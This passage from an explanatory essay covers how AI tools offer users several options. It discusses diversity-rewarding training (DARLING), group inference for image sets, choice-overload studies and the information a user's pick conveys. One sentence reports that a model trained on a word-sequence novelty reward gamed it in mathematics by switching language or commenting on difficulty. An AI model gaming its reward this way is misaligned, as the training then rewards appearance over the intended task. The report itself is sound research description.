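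Multiplying also keeps the reward for nonsense low. If the fourth motto were gibberish with a quality of 1, its reward would be 1 and the average would be 2.3, so training would make it less likely even though it is original.

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real requests to ChatGPT, with eight answers per request. The table compares the original models with versions trained on quality alone and versions trained with DARLING. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the model's answers won in AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and the win rate is corrected for answer length.

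| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 5.28 | 31.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, quality only | 2.08 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original | 2.95 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, quality only | 2.31 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4 |

Training the smaller model on quality alone reduced its variety by more than half. Training it with DARLING, which also rewards variety, preserved all of it and still produced better answers, as judged by GPT-4o. When asked four separate times for one shop to try first for a leather wallet, the original 70B model recommended Amazon every time. The DARLING version recommended Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, for different reasons.

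The count of distinct answers may overstate the variety. Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same hand-labelled pairs that Zhang, Diddee and colleagues had used for NoveltyBench, and then measured variety with NoveltyBench. A model that had learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes could therefore score well on the benchmark too. Mathematics provides a more independent check, because a program can verify the answers. Given 128 attempts at each competition problem, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 61 per cent after training with DARLING and 53 per cent after training on correctness alone. Its success rate on a single attempt was also higher with DARLING, at 27 per cent compared with 23. So at least some of the added variety consisted of approaches that worked.

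The measure of difference used in training matters a great deal. Li and colleagues also tried rewarding answers for four-word sequences that no other answer contained. With this reward, the smaller Llama model used new wording but gave only 3.59 distinct answers. In mathematics, the model often earned the reward by switching to another language or remarking on how hard the problem was.

In DARLING, leaving out one step of the standard method mattered almost as much. That step divides the differences in reward by their spread within the group, which magnifies tiny, mostly accidental differences when all the answers score about the same. With the step put back, the smaller model gave 3.35 distinct answers instead of 5.49. In quality-only training, omitting the step raised the count only from 2.08 to 2.28, so rewarding diversity and omitting the step together achieved far more than the sum of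 their separate effects.

After training, a maker can generate varied drafts in parallel without extra computation. But the change affects every request, including those where the user wants one consistent answer. On difficult general prompts, the DARLING version won 31 per cent of comparisons and the quality-only version won 34 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Choosing a set from a larger pool

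A system can also leave the model unchanged, generate more candidates than it needs, and show a varied subset. *Design Galleries* did this in 1997 with 4,000 lighting images, selecting the subset almost entirely for variety. Parmar and colleagues' method, *group inference*, weighs variety against quality.

Each candidate *i* gets a quality score *uᵢ*, which in their main tests measures how well the image matches the prompt. Each pair gets a difference score *bᵢⱼ*, which compares features of the two images that another model, DINOv2, has extracted. Out of *M* candidates, the system shows the *K* for which this total is highest:

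Σ *uᵢ* + λ Σ *bᵢⱼ*

The first sum covers the chosen images, and the second covers every pair among them. The weight λ sets how much the differences between images count relative to their quality.

Suppose the secretary's tool has drawn three logos and can show only two. Logos 1 and 2 are both mountain badges, with quality scores of 0.90 and 0.88. Logo 3 is a rougher drawing of a boot and scores 0.70. The difference scores are 0.05 between the two mountains, 0.60 between logos 1 and 3, and 0.55 between logos 2 and 3.

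| Set | Total with λ = 0 | Total with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.78 | 1.83 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.60 | 2.20 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.58 | 2.13 |

When λ is 0, difference doesn't count and the tool shows both mountains, but when λ is 1, it shows the better mountain and the boot. The switch happens where 1.78 + 0.05λ equals 1.60 + 0.60λ, at a λ of about 0.33. The formula doesn't determine which side of 0.33 is right for a hiking club. The same λ also favours variety more strongly in larger sets, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of images, from six pairs in a set of four to 28 in a set of eight.

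There are 635,376 ways to choose four images from 64, and standard optimisation software can search them. Generating the 64 images is the slow part, taking over three minutes on a powerful processor with a large image model. Parmar and colleagues avoid most of this work by discarding candidates early. At every step from noise to picture, the model's current prediction can serve as a rough preview of the finished image. After five steps, scores based on these previews correlate with the final scores at above 0.7 for ordinary models. For models built to generate images in very few steps, the correlation exceeds 0.95 after one step.

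The system can score the previews, keep the half that scores best as a group, and repeat until four remain. If a picture takes 20 steps, the model runs 64 times in the first step, then 32, 16 and 8 times, and then 4 times in each of the remaining 16 steps. That makes 184 runs, compared with 1,280 for finishing all 64 pictures. Four ordinary images would take only 80 runs, so the varied set takes 2.3 times as many, not counting the time needed to score the candidates.

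Selecting options from a pool of generated images can't add variety that the pool lacks. For "A photo of a Ferrari", one model drew only red cars, so group inference could vary the angle but not the colour. Photographs of Albert Einstein all came out in black and white. A tool could avoid this by planning the attributes before generating the images, for example by putting "blue" in some of the Ferrari prompts.

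*Particle guidance*, a method by Gabriele Corso and others, generates several images at once and, at each step of generation, adjusts them to increase the differences between them. In principle, it can therefore produce images that independent sampling would hardly ever produce. Parmar and colleagues, who have a competing method, report that it increases variety but makes the images look less natural, because the adjustments can push them away from what the model has learned to generate. It also needs a lot of memory, which in practice limits it to sets of about four images. Its difference measure must let the program calculate how a small change to an image would alter the score, whereas group inference needs only the score itself.

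### Does a more varied set serve the user better?

Parmar and colleagues collected 23,226 judgements from people on Amazon's crowdwork site. Some raters saw two sets of four images and chose the more varied set, while others saw two single images and chose the better one. With the model FLUX.1 Dev, raters preferred group inference to particle guidance in 81 per cent of comparisons on variety and 79 per cent on quality. With a faster version of the model, those figures fell to 56 and 62 per cent. Group inference was only slightly ahead of interval guidance, which applies classifier-free guidance during some of the steps. With FLUX.1 Dev, raters preferred group inference in 53 per cent of those comparisons on variety and 58 per cent on quality.

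The raters never compared group inference with ordinary independent sampling, which is what most users would otherwise get. Automatic scores for both quality and variety did rise as the pool grew from 4 candidates, when no selection takes place, to 128, but the method uses those same scores to make its selection.

More importantly, the raters had no task of their own, so they could judge which set was more varied but not whether it contained a logo they needed. A more varied set can be less likely to contain one. Suppose 80 per cent of people who ask for a hiking logo want a mountain, 10 per cent want a boot and 10 per cent want a goat, and that any drawing of the right subject has a 50 per cent chance of suiting them. A set of four mountains gives 75 per cent of these people something they can use (0.8 × 0.94). Raters would call a set of two mountains, a boot and a goat more varied, but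 it satisfies only 70 per cent (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5). If only half want a mountain and the rest are evenly split between the boot and the goat, the mixed set satisfies about 63 per cent and the four mountains 47.

To tell which case applies, a toolmaker has to know what its users want, and none of these studies measured that. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had people rate how different two texts were. The writers who tried Luminate worked on a task that the researchers had given them for the session. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues say that NoveltyBench does not address how much diversity users want, and they call for studies of real users. Mode collapse is still a good reason to expect that more variety would help, but the evidence so far shows only that these methods produce sets that look more varied and, in DARLING's case, that more attempts at a maths problem end in a correct answer.

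### Who decides which differences matter?

Each of these methods requires someone to decide what counts as different, and that person is rarely the user. In group inference, the tool's builder decides by choosing the difference score. When Parmar and colleagues used the prompt "a giant neon rose", ordinary sampling gave four red roses in similar poses. Using a score that compared colours gave blue, orange and pink roses, while using the DINOv2 score gave different poses and camera angles.

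The hiking club might care about neither if its main worry is whether the logo will still be legible when stitched on a cap. Group inference could take this into account, since it accepts scores of any kind, including judgements by a language model that can look at images. But such judgements would be slow, and the method saves time only if each comparison is quick, because reducing 64 candidates to four by repeated halving takes 2,660 pairwise comparisons.

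In DARLING, the people who labelled the training pairs decided which differences count. They followed NoveltyBench's rule, which mostly disregards style, so a formal and a chatty version of the same letter would count as one answer and earn little reward for diversity, even if a user wanted to choose between them. Luminate readily offers tone as an attribute because a language model lists it among the things that matter in a text. The model may be less likely to list a concern as specific as stitching.

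Luminate also lets users add their own attributes, but the 14 writers clicked to arrange their options by an attribute only 1.8 times each on average during the session, and at least one never did. Some said they had too little time to learn all the features. If people also seldom touch such controls in everyday use, though, the attributes a tool starts with will largely determine which differences they see.

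## How many options help before choosing becomes a burden?

Each additional option might be better than the ones already shown, but the user has to look at it to find out. The likely improvement shrinks as the set grows, while the eighth draft takes about as long to read as the first, so at some point another option is no longer worth the time it takes to review.

### How good is the best of several?

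Suppose the hiking club's secretary would rate a chat tool's mottos at 6 out of 10 on average, and her ratings follow a bell curve (a *normal distribution*) with a *standard deviation* of 1, so about two-thirds of the mottos would get between 5 and 7. The better of two independent mottos would average 6.56, the best of four 7.03 and the best of eight 7.42. She therefore gains more from going from one motto to two than from four to eight.

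The user's ratings of mottos from one model are often not independent, because she may like or dislike an idea they all share. The correlation between her ratings, ρ, measures how closely they rise and fall together. It is 0 if knowing one motto's rating doesn't help predict the next, and 1 if she would rate every motto in the set the same.

To see what correlation does, we can split each motto's distance from the average into a part that the whole set shares and a part that belongs to that motto alone. The shared part makes up a fraction ρ of the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Picking the best motto can't improve the shared part, because every motto has it. It can only exploit the individual part, whose standard deviation is √(1 − ρ). Therefore

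gain from picking the best = √(1 − ρ) × gain with independent options

The table gives the gain in standard deviations, which in this example are also points on her scale.

| Number of options | Gain if independent | Gain if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.45 |

With a correlation of 0.9, eight mottos help her less than two independent ones would, and she would need 17 to match them. A toolmaker can therefore often help her more by varying the options than by adding more, as long as the variety doesn't lower their average quality. A computer's similarity score doesn't measure ρ, though. Two jokes, for instance, may have nothing else in common and still rise and fall together in her ratings because she finds all jokes unsuitable for a trail sign.

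The calculation also assumes that she can tell which motto is best. If her impressions correlate with the mottos' real quality at 0.5, she gets half the gain, so the best-looking of four independent mottos is about 0.5 points above average instead of 1.03. She probably judges mottos better than that, but someone choosing among four rewrites of a program may not, because code that looks tidy can contain a serious mistake.

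### Setting the gain against the reading

Now suppose the nuisance of looking at one more motto offsets a gain of 0.05 points. She should keep adding mottos as long as the next one raises the expected best by more than that. With independent mottos, the tenth adds 0.054 and the eleventh 0.048, so she should stop at ten. If the options are longer and the nuisance of each offsets 0.15 points, she should stop at four.

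| Cost of looking at one option | Best number if independent | Best number if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 2 |

These costs are invented, and they depend on the stakes as well as the reading time. A logo that the club will have stitched on 200 caps deserves a longer look than a text message. The cost per option may also rise with the size of the set. If she keeps the best motto so far in mind and compares each new one with it, eight mottos take seven comparisons. If she compares every pair, they take 28. (NoveltyBench's utility score models the reader's patience instead.)

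In this model, too many options waste some of her time but never leave her with a worse motto, because she can stop reading whenever she likes. *Choice overload* is the stronger claim that a larger set can cause people to choose worse, feel less satisfied with their choice, or choose nothing.

### The jam experiment

The best-known evidence for choice overload comes from an experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. In an upscale California grocery store, they set up a tasting table with either six jams or 24 and gave every visitor to the table a coupon for a dollar off. *Is less always more?* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that 30 per cent of the people offered six jams bought one, compared with 3 per cent of those offered 24.

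If a larger selection only made shoppers more likely to find a jam they wanted, more of them would have bought one, which is the opposite of what happened. If over 30 per cent bought from a selection of six, about 76 per cent should buy from a selection of 24, assuming the jams are equally popular and independent (1 − 0.7⁴).

The smaller display sold more jam in total, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*. The larger display attracted more people, and some may only have been curious, but that can't fully explain why a smaller percentage of its visitors bought jam.

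### Why the average effect is close to zero

Later experiments gave very mixed results. *Can there ever be too many options?* (Scheibehenne, Todd and Greifeneder, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants in total. On average, having more options made virtually no difference, but the results varied considerably between studies. The researchers found several conditions that might be necessary for choice overload, but none that was sufficient.

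In 2015, Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman published another such analysis, which asked when overload occurs rather than how large it is on average. They linked it to complicated sets, difficult decisions, the person's goal and uncertainty about one's own preferences. The last is the most relevant here. A shopper who wants raspberry jam can find it among 24 jars and ignore the rest, but someone with no favourite has to work out what makes a jam good while comparing them, and each new jar may add something else to consider.

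Both analyses can be right. For example, extra options might raise satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations among people who know what they want and lower it by the same amount among people who don't. If half of all experiments recruited the first group and half recruited the second, the average effect would be zero even though the second group experienced overload. A condition can also make overload more likely without producing it every time, so finding such conditions doesn't contradict Scheibehenne and colleagues' failure to find a sufficient one.

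It is less clear whether these conditions can predict overload in a new setting. There are many ways to sort a few dozen experiments, and some will separate the good results from the bad by luck. A better test is to make the prediction first, as Yeung, Leung and colleagues (2025) did in *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*. They offered 652 people one, four or 16 mental health exercises, with the option of doing none. Because anxiety takes up attention, they predicted that people with more anxiety would do better with fewer options.

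Instead, more anxious participants were more satisfied with their chosen exercise, and reported more improvement afterwards, when they had picked it from 16 options. The researchers call this evidence tentative and suggest that people in distress may benefit more from finding an exercise that suits them. They also asked participants beforehand whether they liked having many choices and found such decisions difficult, but found no evidence that the answers affected which set size worked best.

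Among participants as a whole, the odds of choosing to do an exercise were between three and four times as high with four or 16 options as with one. Compared with one option, satisfaction with the decision was 0.24 standard deviations higher with four and 0.36 higher with 16. This pattern fits the best-of-several calculation, in which each added option helps less, and there was no sign of a decline at 16.

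### Two recommendations sold more than four

The strongest evidence for overload online comes from a much larger experiment. In *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems*, Long, Sun and colleagues (2025) varied how many products a shopping platform recommended to 1.6 million people. The platform was Alibaba's, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Customers who asked a seller about a product and didn't buy anything within five minutes got an automated message showing that product, either alone or with one, two or three similar ones chosen by an algorithm.

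People were most likely to buy when the message contained two products. Purchases fell when it contained more, and Long and colleagues attribute as much as 64 per cent of that fall to people who didn't click on any product. This suggests that a longer list can put people off before they examine any product in detail. The researchers suggest that people may expect to regret a wrong choice more when they have more products to choose from.

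The fall was larger on working days and for expensive items, beauty products, electronics, and food and drink. Overload was less likely for clothing and accessories. UCLA Anderson Review links the working-day result to how busy people are. If so, the effort of considering an option would depend on how busy the user is that day as well as on the option itself.

This is good evidence that three options can be too many in some settings, but these shoppers, unlike someone who requests four logos, had not asked for alternatives. They had asked a question about one product, and the extra recommendations may have distracted them from it.

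*Exploring Choice Overload in Related Article Recommendations in Digital Libraries* (2017) also used a large sample, with 3.4 million recommendations of academic articles. Showing ten related articles instead of one only doubled the number of clicks, and the paper concludes that readers might quickly feel overloaded. That doesn't follow from the clicks. The total still rose, which looks more like shrinking gains than overload. A reader who wants one more article has no reason to open ten, and if the list starts with the closest match, the articles further down will get fewer clicks.

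### Do people welcome 60 suggestions from ChatGPT?

*Decisions with ChatGPT* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) argues that people react differently to long lists when an AI system provides them. In one of its studies, 315 Americans imagined asking ChatGPT for the most popular songs and saw a screenshot with three, 30 or 60 of them. The average stated intention to buy one of the songs, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.32 with three songs, 3.46 with 30 and 3.83 with 60. Satisfaction with the list also rose slightly.

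Participants also rated the number of songs on a scale where 4 meant optimal and 7 meant too many. Those who saw 60 songs gave an average rating of 5.41, so they tended to consider that too many, even though they were a little more satisfied than those who saw three. In a similar study with lists of up to 30 songs, the list of ten came closest to optimal, at 4.25.

Two more studies asked people to imagine planning a trip to Kyoto. The table shows how strongly they intended to visit the recommended places, again on a scale from 1 to 7. The studies used different participants.

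| Source of the list | Shorter list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.84 (3 places) | 5.28 (70 places) |
| Friend who knows Kyoto | 5.64 (3 places) | 5.24 (70 places) |
| ChatGPT | 4.93 (10 places) | 5.05 (60 places) |
| Online travel agency | 5.16 (10 places) | 4.36 (60 places) |

ChatGPT's long list did no better than the friend's. People trusted a short list from a friend more than one from ChatGPT, so only the friend had an advantage to lose by offering 70 suggestions. The gain from three ChatGPT suggestions to 70 narrowly missed statistical significance, and going from ten to 60 made no detectable difference. These results are evidence that long lists from ChatGPT did not lower people's ratings. They are weaker evidence for the positive response to large lists that Kim and colleagues describe.

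Nobody in these four studies had to commit to a single item. A traveller can visit several temples, so a list of 70 places in Kyoto is partly a collection to draw on, and a longer list gives more of what the person asked for. By contrast, four versions of one email are alternatives, because the user will send only one.

### How choosing a draft differs from choosing jam

The secretary is less likely than the jam shopper to choose nothing. A shopper who leaves the table without buying jam loses very little, but the secretary needs a letter to a landowner by Friday, and if she rejects all the drafts, she has to write it herself or ask again. If four drafts are too many for her, she will probably send the first tolerable one without reading the rest instead. A company that counts how often users pick a draft would see no problem.

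A mistaken pick also matters less with drafts than with jars of jam, because the user can move the opening of one draft into another or delete a sentence she dislikes. If fear of regret causes some of the overload shoppers feel, people choosing among editable drafts should feel less of it.

In other ways, drafts are harder to choose between than jams. Jam comes with a label, a price and perhaps a familiar brand, so a shopper can dismiss most jars without tasting them. A new draft has no reputation, and the user has to read it to learn what it says. The drafts may also differ in just a few sentences, which the user has to find.

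People often turn to a set of drafts because they don't yet know what they want. According to Chernev and colleagues, this uncertainty makes overload more likely. But uncertain users can also learn the most from seeing a range of possibilities, so a tool that shows only two to avoid overwhelming them may hide the idea they would have liked best. This may be why several writers found Luminate useful but its 40 options overwhelming.

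### One, three or six phrases at a time

*The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021) directly tested how the number of AI-generated options affects writing. Its 156 participants each wrote four short emails in a web editor, such as birthday wishes to a manager. They wrote one email without help and the others with a list of one, three or six suggested continuations, which appeared whenever they paused. Each suggestion was up to four words long and came from GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers had trained further on business emails.

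| | None | One | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from which the writer kept a suggestion | – | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Accepted suggestions the writer then changed | – | 26% | 20% | 18% |
| Suggested words in the finished email | – | 14.7 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| Time to choose a suggestion (seconds) | – | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Time to finish the email (seconds) | 196 | 188 | 209 | 247 |

With more suggestions, writers more often found one they could use and less often had to alter it. But they took 26 per cent longer to write emails with six suggestions than with none. The differences in time between none, one and three suggestions were small enough to be due to chance.

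The benefit was also much smaller than covering would predict for independent options. If one suggestion is useful 10 per cent of the time, at least one of six independent ones should be useful 47 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁶), and the writers kept one from only 19 per cent of the lists. One likely reason is that the system showed the continuations it considered most probable, without trying to make them differ. The lower suggestions were also less probable ones, and writers may not have read that far. (Position can sway a choice by itself, which matters for what a pick reveals.)

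Three suggestions seem a reasonable compromise. Sixty-two per cent of the writers called three "just right", compared with 34 per cent for one and 44 per cent for six. In an earlier trial, 30 people could set the number, up to 20. They mostly tried the extremes, and afterwards their median preference was four. Buschek and colleagues point out that these preferences may partly reflect the trial's default, which was also four, and what people are used to from phone keyboards.

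The best number also depended on the writer. Going from one suggestion to six increased the chance of accepting one considerably more for non-native English speakers than for native speakers, who made up about 40 per cent of the participants. Non-native speakers gain more from a phrase they wouldn't have found themselves, and this may well outweigh the extra seconds. In their comments, 22 per cent of all participants praised the suggestions as inspiration, and 15 per cent mentioned efficiency.

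Choosing between whole emails is a different task from choosing between phrases. Six four-word phrases add up to 24 words at most, while six emails of the length these people wrote would add up to about 275. The system also interrupted them repeatedly with new lists, whereas a user who asks for drafts chooses once. The suggestions came from GPT-2, and a current model would make far better ones. The experiment shows that extra options can be useful and slow people down at the same time, but the preferred number, three, doesn't apply to drafts. Acceptance rates also don't measure whether the emails got better.

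### Displays that make comparison cheaper

If reading limits the number of options, a tool can offer more of them by reducing how much the user has to read. Suppose the secretary gets nine versions of her letter to the landowner, each 120 words long. Reading all of them at 240 words a minute takes four and a half minutes. But if 80 of the words are the same in every version, a display that separates them from the rest lets her read them only once. She then has 440 words to read, which takes less than two minutes.

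In *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) built several displays of this kind. They had interviewed eight people who develop or study systems based on language models. All eight compared outputs by hand, often in spreadsheets, and one, a start-up founder, had printed out a thousand outputs and read them all.

Their simplest display highlights long runs of words that occur in more than one text, with a different colour for each run. Another highlights the five most distinctive words in each text, meaning those frequent in it and rare in the others. This would quickly show the secretary that only one letter mentions insurance.

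The third method, Positional Diction Clustering, looks for sentences that serve the same purpose in different texts. It groups sentences that share many words and appear at about the same place, such as the sentence near the end of each letter that asks for a reply. The tool can lay the letters out in a grid and give matching sentences the same colour, or it can list all nine versions of the opening, then all nine versions of the request, and so on. It prints a word in grey if it repeats the one directly above, so the differences stand out. A sentence without a counterpart appears in its own group. Gero and colleagues expected this layout to help people combine parts of several texts and notice unusual ones.

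Twenty-four graduate students tested the displays. In one task, each student saw nine AI rewrites of an email, such as a request to a professor for a recommendation. They had up to three minutes to choose the version closest to what they would send, and two more to edit it. Some used the new displays and some used a plain list. The displays made no significant difference to how long the students took or how willing they were to send the result, and everyone rated their final email above 5 out of 7.

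Gero and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy for the displays to help. In pilot tests, people usually chose from the nine emails within two and a half minutes, so they were already coping. A study with 24 people could also have missed a moderate benefit. In a much more demanding task, students had to list differences between 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. Across the controlled study and eight case studies of people's own projects, the researchers found that the displays made some tasks feasible that participants had thought too difficult to attempt. People often hesitated to look at so many texts at once until they saw the displays. If overload mostly keeps people from starting, as the Alibaba results suggest, such displays might reduce it.

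All these displays compare wording, which can be misleading. "We will repair the fence" and "we will not repair the fence" match almost completely, while two letters that make the same offer in different words look unrelated. A tool could instead summarise each draft in a line, much as Luminate does. Gero and colleagues kept the full text on screen because their interviewees had found that automatic analysis rarely captured what they were looking for. A summary has to leave things out, and users who don't yet know what they want can't say beforehand which omissions would matter.

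### Why text takes longer to compare than images

The secretary can see four logos at once. Within a second or two she notices that one is green and another has a goat, and she can look back and forth between any two. Four letters in the same grid look alike until she reads them. She has to read them one at a time, so when she reaches the fourth she is comparing it with her memory of the first. Skimming is faster, but Gero and colleagues note that it demands concentration and constant decisions about what to skip.

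Their grid borrows from the way people lay out AI-generated images. They hoped that a fixed place on the screen would help users remember each text, since people often recall where on a page they read something. Similarly, the highlighting lets users see differences they would otherwise have to find by reading.

Some images take time to compare. A secretary choosing a club logo with a goat on it must inspect every option closely if the club's name has to be spelled correctly or the goat needs four legs. Some text, on the other hand, is easy to compare once it is in visual form. A programmer can preview competing web pages, for example, though somebody still has to read the code of the version they keep.

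A tool can also offer more options than it shows at once. *Design Galleries* did this with its rows of eight images. A tool for writing letters might show two contrasting drafts and show more only on request. If each logo the secretary looks at subtracts 0.05 points and each letter the secretary reads subtracts 0.15, the earlier calculation supports showing four logos but only two letters when the options are closely correlated.

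## How much does one pick tell the system?

A pick from four logos is like an answer to a multiple-choice question, so the tool can learn only a limited amount from it. How much it learns within that limit depends on how the logos differ and how reliably the secretary clicks the one closest to what she wants.

### Counting in bits

A *bit* is the information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. If the secretary might have any of 256 logos in mind, one bit leaves 128 of them and eight bits leave one. When some possibilities are likelier than others, *entropy* measures the uncertainty:

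*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability that she has intent *i*. For 256 equally likely intents, *H* is 8 bits. The information in a pick is the entropy before the pick minus the average entropy after it.

We get the same number if we start from the pick instead of the intent:

information = *H*(pick) − *H*(pick | intent)

The first term is the uncertainty about which option she will click. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if her intent were known, because she might be torn between two options or make a mistake. The first term is at most log₂ *k*, when all *k* options are equally likely, and the second can't be negative, so a pick yields at most log₂ *k* bits on average. That is 1 bit for two options, 2 bits for four and 3 bits for eight.

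Doubling the number of options therefore adds at most one bit, though it may double the amount the user has to read. Nearly identical options lower the limit. If the secretary can't tell two of the four logos apart, the set is effectively three options, and a pick gives at most 1.58 bits.

### Finding one logo in 256

Suppose the club's logo can vary on four attributes, each with four values:

| Attribute | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
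|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | boot | mountain | goat | tent |
| Colour | black | green | red | blue |
| Border | circle | square | shield | none |
| Lettering | initials | full name | founding year | none |

That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible logos. If the tool assigns them equal probability, it needs 8 bits of information to identify the one the user wants.

The system could begin with four logos that differ only in subject, all of them black, in a circle and with the club's initials. If the secretary always clicks the subject she wants, her pick provides the full 2 bits and leaves 64 possible logos. A second set that varies only the colour leaves 16, a third that varies the border leaves four, and a fourth that varies the lettering leaves one. No series of four-option sets can reliably identify her logo in fewer rounds, because three picks provide at most 6 of the 8 bits needed.

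The drawback is that the early sets may contain nothing she would use. Three times out of four, all the logos in the first set are the wrong colour.

### Which attribute drove the pick?

The tool could instead make the four logos differ on every attribute. The first would have value 1 on every attribute (a black boot in a circle with initials), the second would have value 2 on every attribute, and so on. Suppose the secretary clicks the logo that matches her intent on the most attributes, breaking ties at random.

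Each logo is still equally likely to be her pick, so *H*(pick) is 2 bits. But ties now add uncertainty. For 36 of the 256 intents, two logos match equally well, which adds 1 bit. For another 24, all four do, which adds 2 bits. The average added uncertainty is (36 × 1 + 24 × 2)/256, or about 0.33 bits, so the pick yields about 2 − 0.33 = 1.67 bits.

Losing a third of a bit is a smaller problem than having the remaining information spread across four features. If she clicks the boot, the chance that she wants a boot rises from 25 to 53 per cent, and so do the chances that she wants black, a circle and initials. The tool can't determine which of these features attracted her, a difficulty known as the *credit-assignment problem*. Her click could have come from any of 91 intents, whereas an error-free pick from the set that varied only the subject leaves 64.

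Varying one attribute at a time avoids the problem. Another remedy is to ask users why they picked an option. Cox, Miller and colleagues (1996), in *Target Testing and the PicHunter Bayesian Multimedia Retrieval System*, describe an image-search system that worked entirely through picks. They suggest adding buttons for colour, texture and other features so that users could indicate why they had chosen an image, and letting users click or circle the part that mattered.

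In the logo example, such a button adds almost one bit. If the secretary clicks the boot and then names one attribute on which it matches her intent, choosing at random if several do, the two clicks together yield about 2.64 bits, more than any single pick from four options could.

### Allowing for mistakes

People sometimes overlook details, lose patience or misjudge a draft, so they don't always click the option that suits them best. A *choice model* describes this with a formula for the probability that a user with a given intent picks each option.

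The simplest kind gives every wrong option the same small probability. Suppose the logos vary only in subject, and the secretary clicks the right one 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Even if the tool knew her intent, 1.36 bits of uncertainty about her click would remain:

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 1.36

The pick therefore yields 2 − 1.36, or about 0.64 bits. A user who is right most of the time provides less than a third as much information as one who never errs. To learn all 8 bits, the tool needs at least 8/0.64 rounds on average, or 12 to 13 instead of four.

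Even that is optimistic. If the tool asks about each attribute three times, which takes 12 rounds, and accepts the most frequent answer, it gets each attribute right about 83 per cent of the time but all four right only 47 per cent of the time. The calculation also assumes her mistakes are independent. If she tends to pick whichever logo comes first, she will repeat the mistake when the tool shows her the logos in the same order again.

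Equal probabilities for all wrong options are unrealistic when some are nearly right. The *softmax* model, also called the logistic or multinomial logit model, makes better options more likely:

*P*(pick *i*) = exp(γ*uᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(γ*uⱼ*)

Here *uᵢ* is the *utility* of option *i*, a number for how well it would suit a user with that intent, and γ measures how well the user tells good options from bad ones. At γ = 0 she clicks at random, and at very high γ she almost always clicks the best option. According to *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020), a user choosing between two options picks the worse one about 27 per cent of the time when their utilities differ by 1/γ, but less than 1 per cent of the time when they differ by 5/γ.

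The figures of 70 and 10 per cent fit this model if the right subject is worth about 1.95/γ more to the secretary than a wrong one. Suppose the lettering matters half as much to her. When the logos differ only in lettering, she clicks the right one 47 per cent of the time, and her pick gives 0.16 bits of information, a quarter of what a pick gives about the subject. Attributes that a user cares less about therefore take many more picks to learn. Mistakes about them also do less harm, which the number of bits doesn't measure.

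### What a sentence or "none of these" can add

If the secretary types "a black boot in a circle, with our initials", she conveys all 8 bits at once. She also names each attribute, so the system doesn't have to work out which one led to her choice. This only works if she knows what she wants, has words for it and is using a tool that can interpret them. People who can describe only part of what they want can describe that part and pick from options for the rest. If she states the subject and colour, she supplies 4 bits and her picks have to supply the other 4. That takes two more rounds if she never makes a mistake, or at least six or seven if she is right 70 per cent of the time.

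A "none of these" button adds a fifth possible answer to a set of four, which raises the limit from 2 bits to log₂ 5, or about 2.32. The button adds no information if one of the options is always right, as with the four subjects in the table. Suppose instead that the club might want any of eight subjects and the tool shows four. Without the button, a secretary who wants one of the missing subjects has to click a logo at random, and a pick yields 1 bit on average. With the button, a click on a logo identifies the subject and yields 3 bits, while "none of these" rules out four subjects and yields 1. Each happens half the time, so the average is 2 bits.

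This assumes that she uses the button only when her subject is missing. People have different standards for what counts as close enough. When Cox and colleagues asked three people to pick the images most like a target, the main difference between them was how often they selected nothing. Without those trials, the three behaved very similarly. The researchers had also told people to select nothing in two situations, when no image was close and when all were equally close. The system therefore left its probabilities as they were after an empty selection, except that it ruled out the four images on display, since the user would have stopped if the target had been among them.

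### How many picks did people need to find a picture?

Cox and colleagues tested PicHunter, a system that held 4,522 stock photographs and showed four at a time. A target photograph stayed on the screen, and the user selected whichever of the four looked most like it, or more than one if they couldn't decide. After each round, the program multiplied each photograph's probability of being the target by the chance that someone looking for that photograph would have made that selection. It then showed the four most probable photographs.

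To predict selections, the system compared photographs on 18 simple features, including contrast, brightness and how much of each photograph was red or green. Its choice model assumed that people judge images by a single feature and tend to select the image nearest to the target on that feature. The model gave every selection a probability above zero, so one mistaken click couldn't eliminate the target.

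| User | Searches | Targets found | Average rounds when found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of PicHunter's creators | 20 | 20 | 53 |
| Programmer from outside the project | 24 | 19 | 57 |
| Eight office secretaries | 11 | 6 | 75 |

The two computer experts took about 55 rounds on average to complete a successful search, compared with about 565 for looking through the photographs at random. Identifying one of 4,522 photographs requires only 12.1 bits, which error-free picks of one photograph from four could in principle supply in six or seven rounds. Spread over 55 rounds, 12.1 bits is about 0.22 bits per round. This figure overstates the system's performance because it leaves out the searches that failed.

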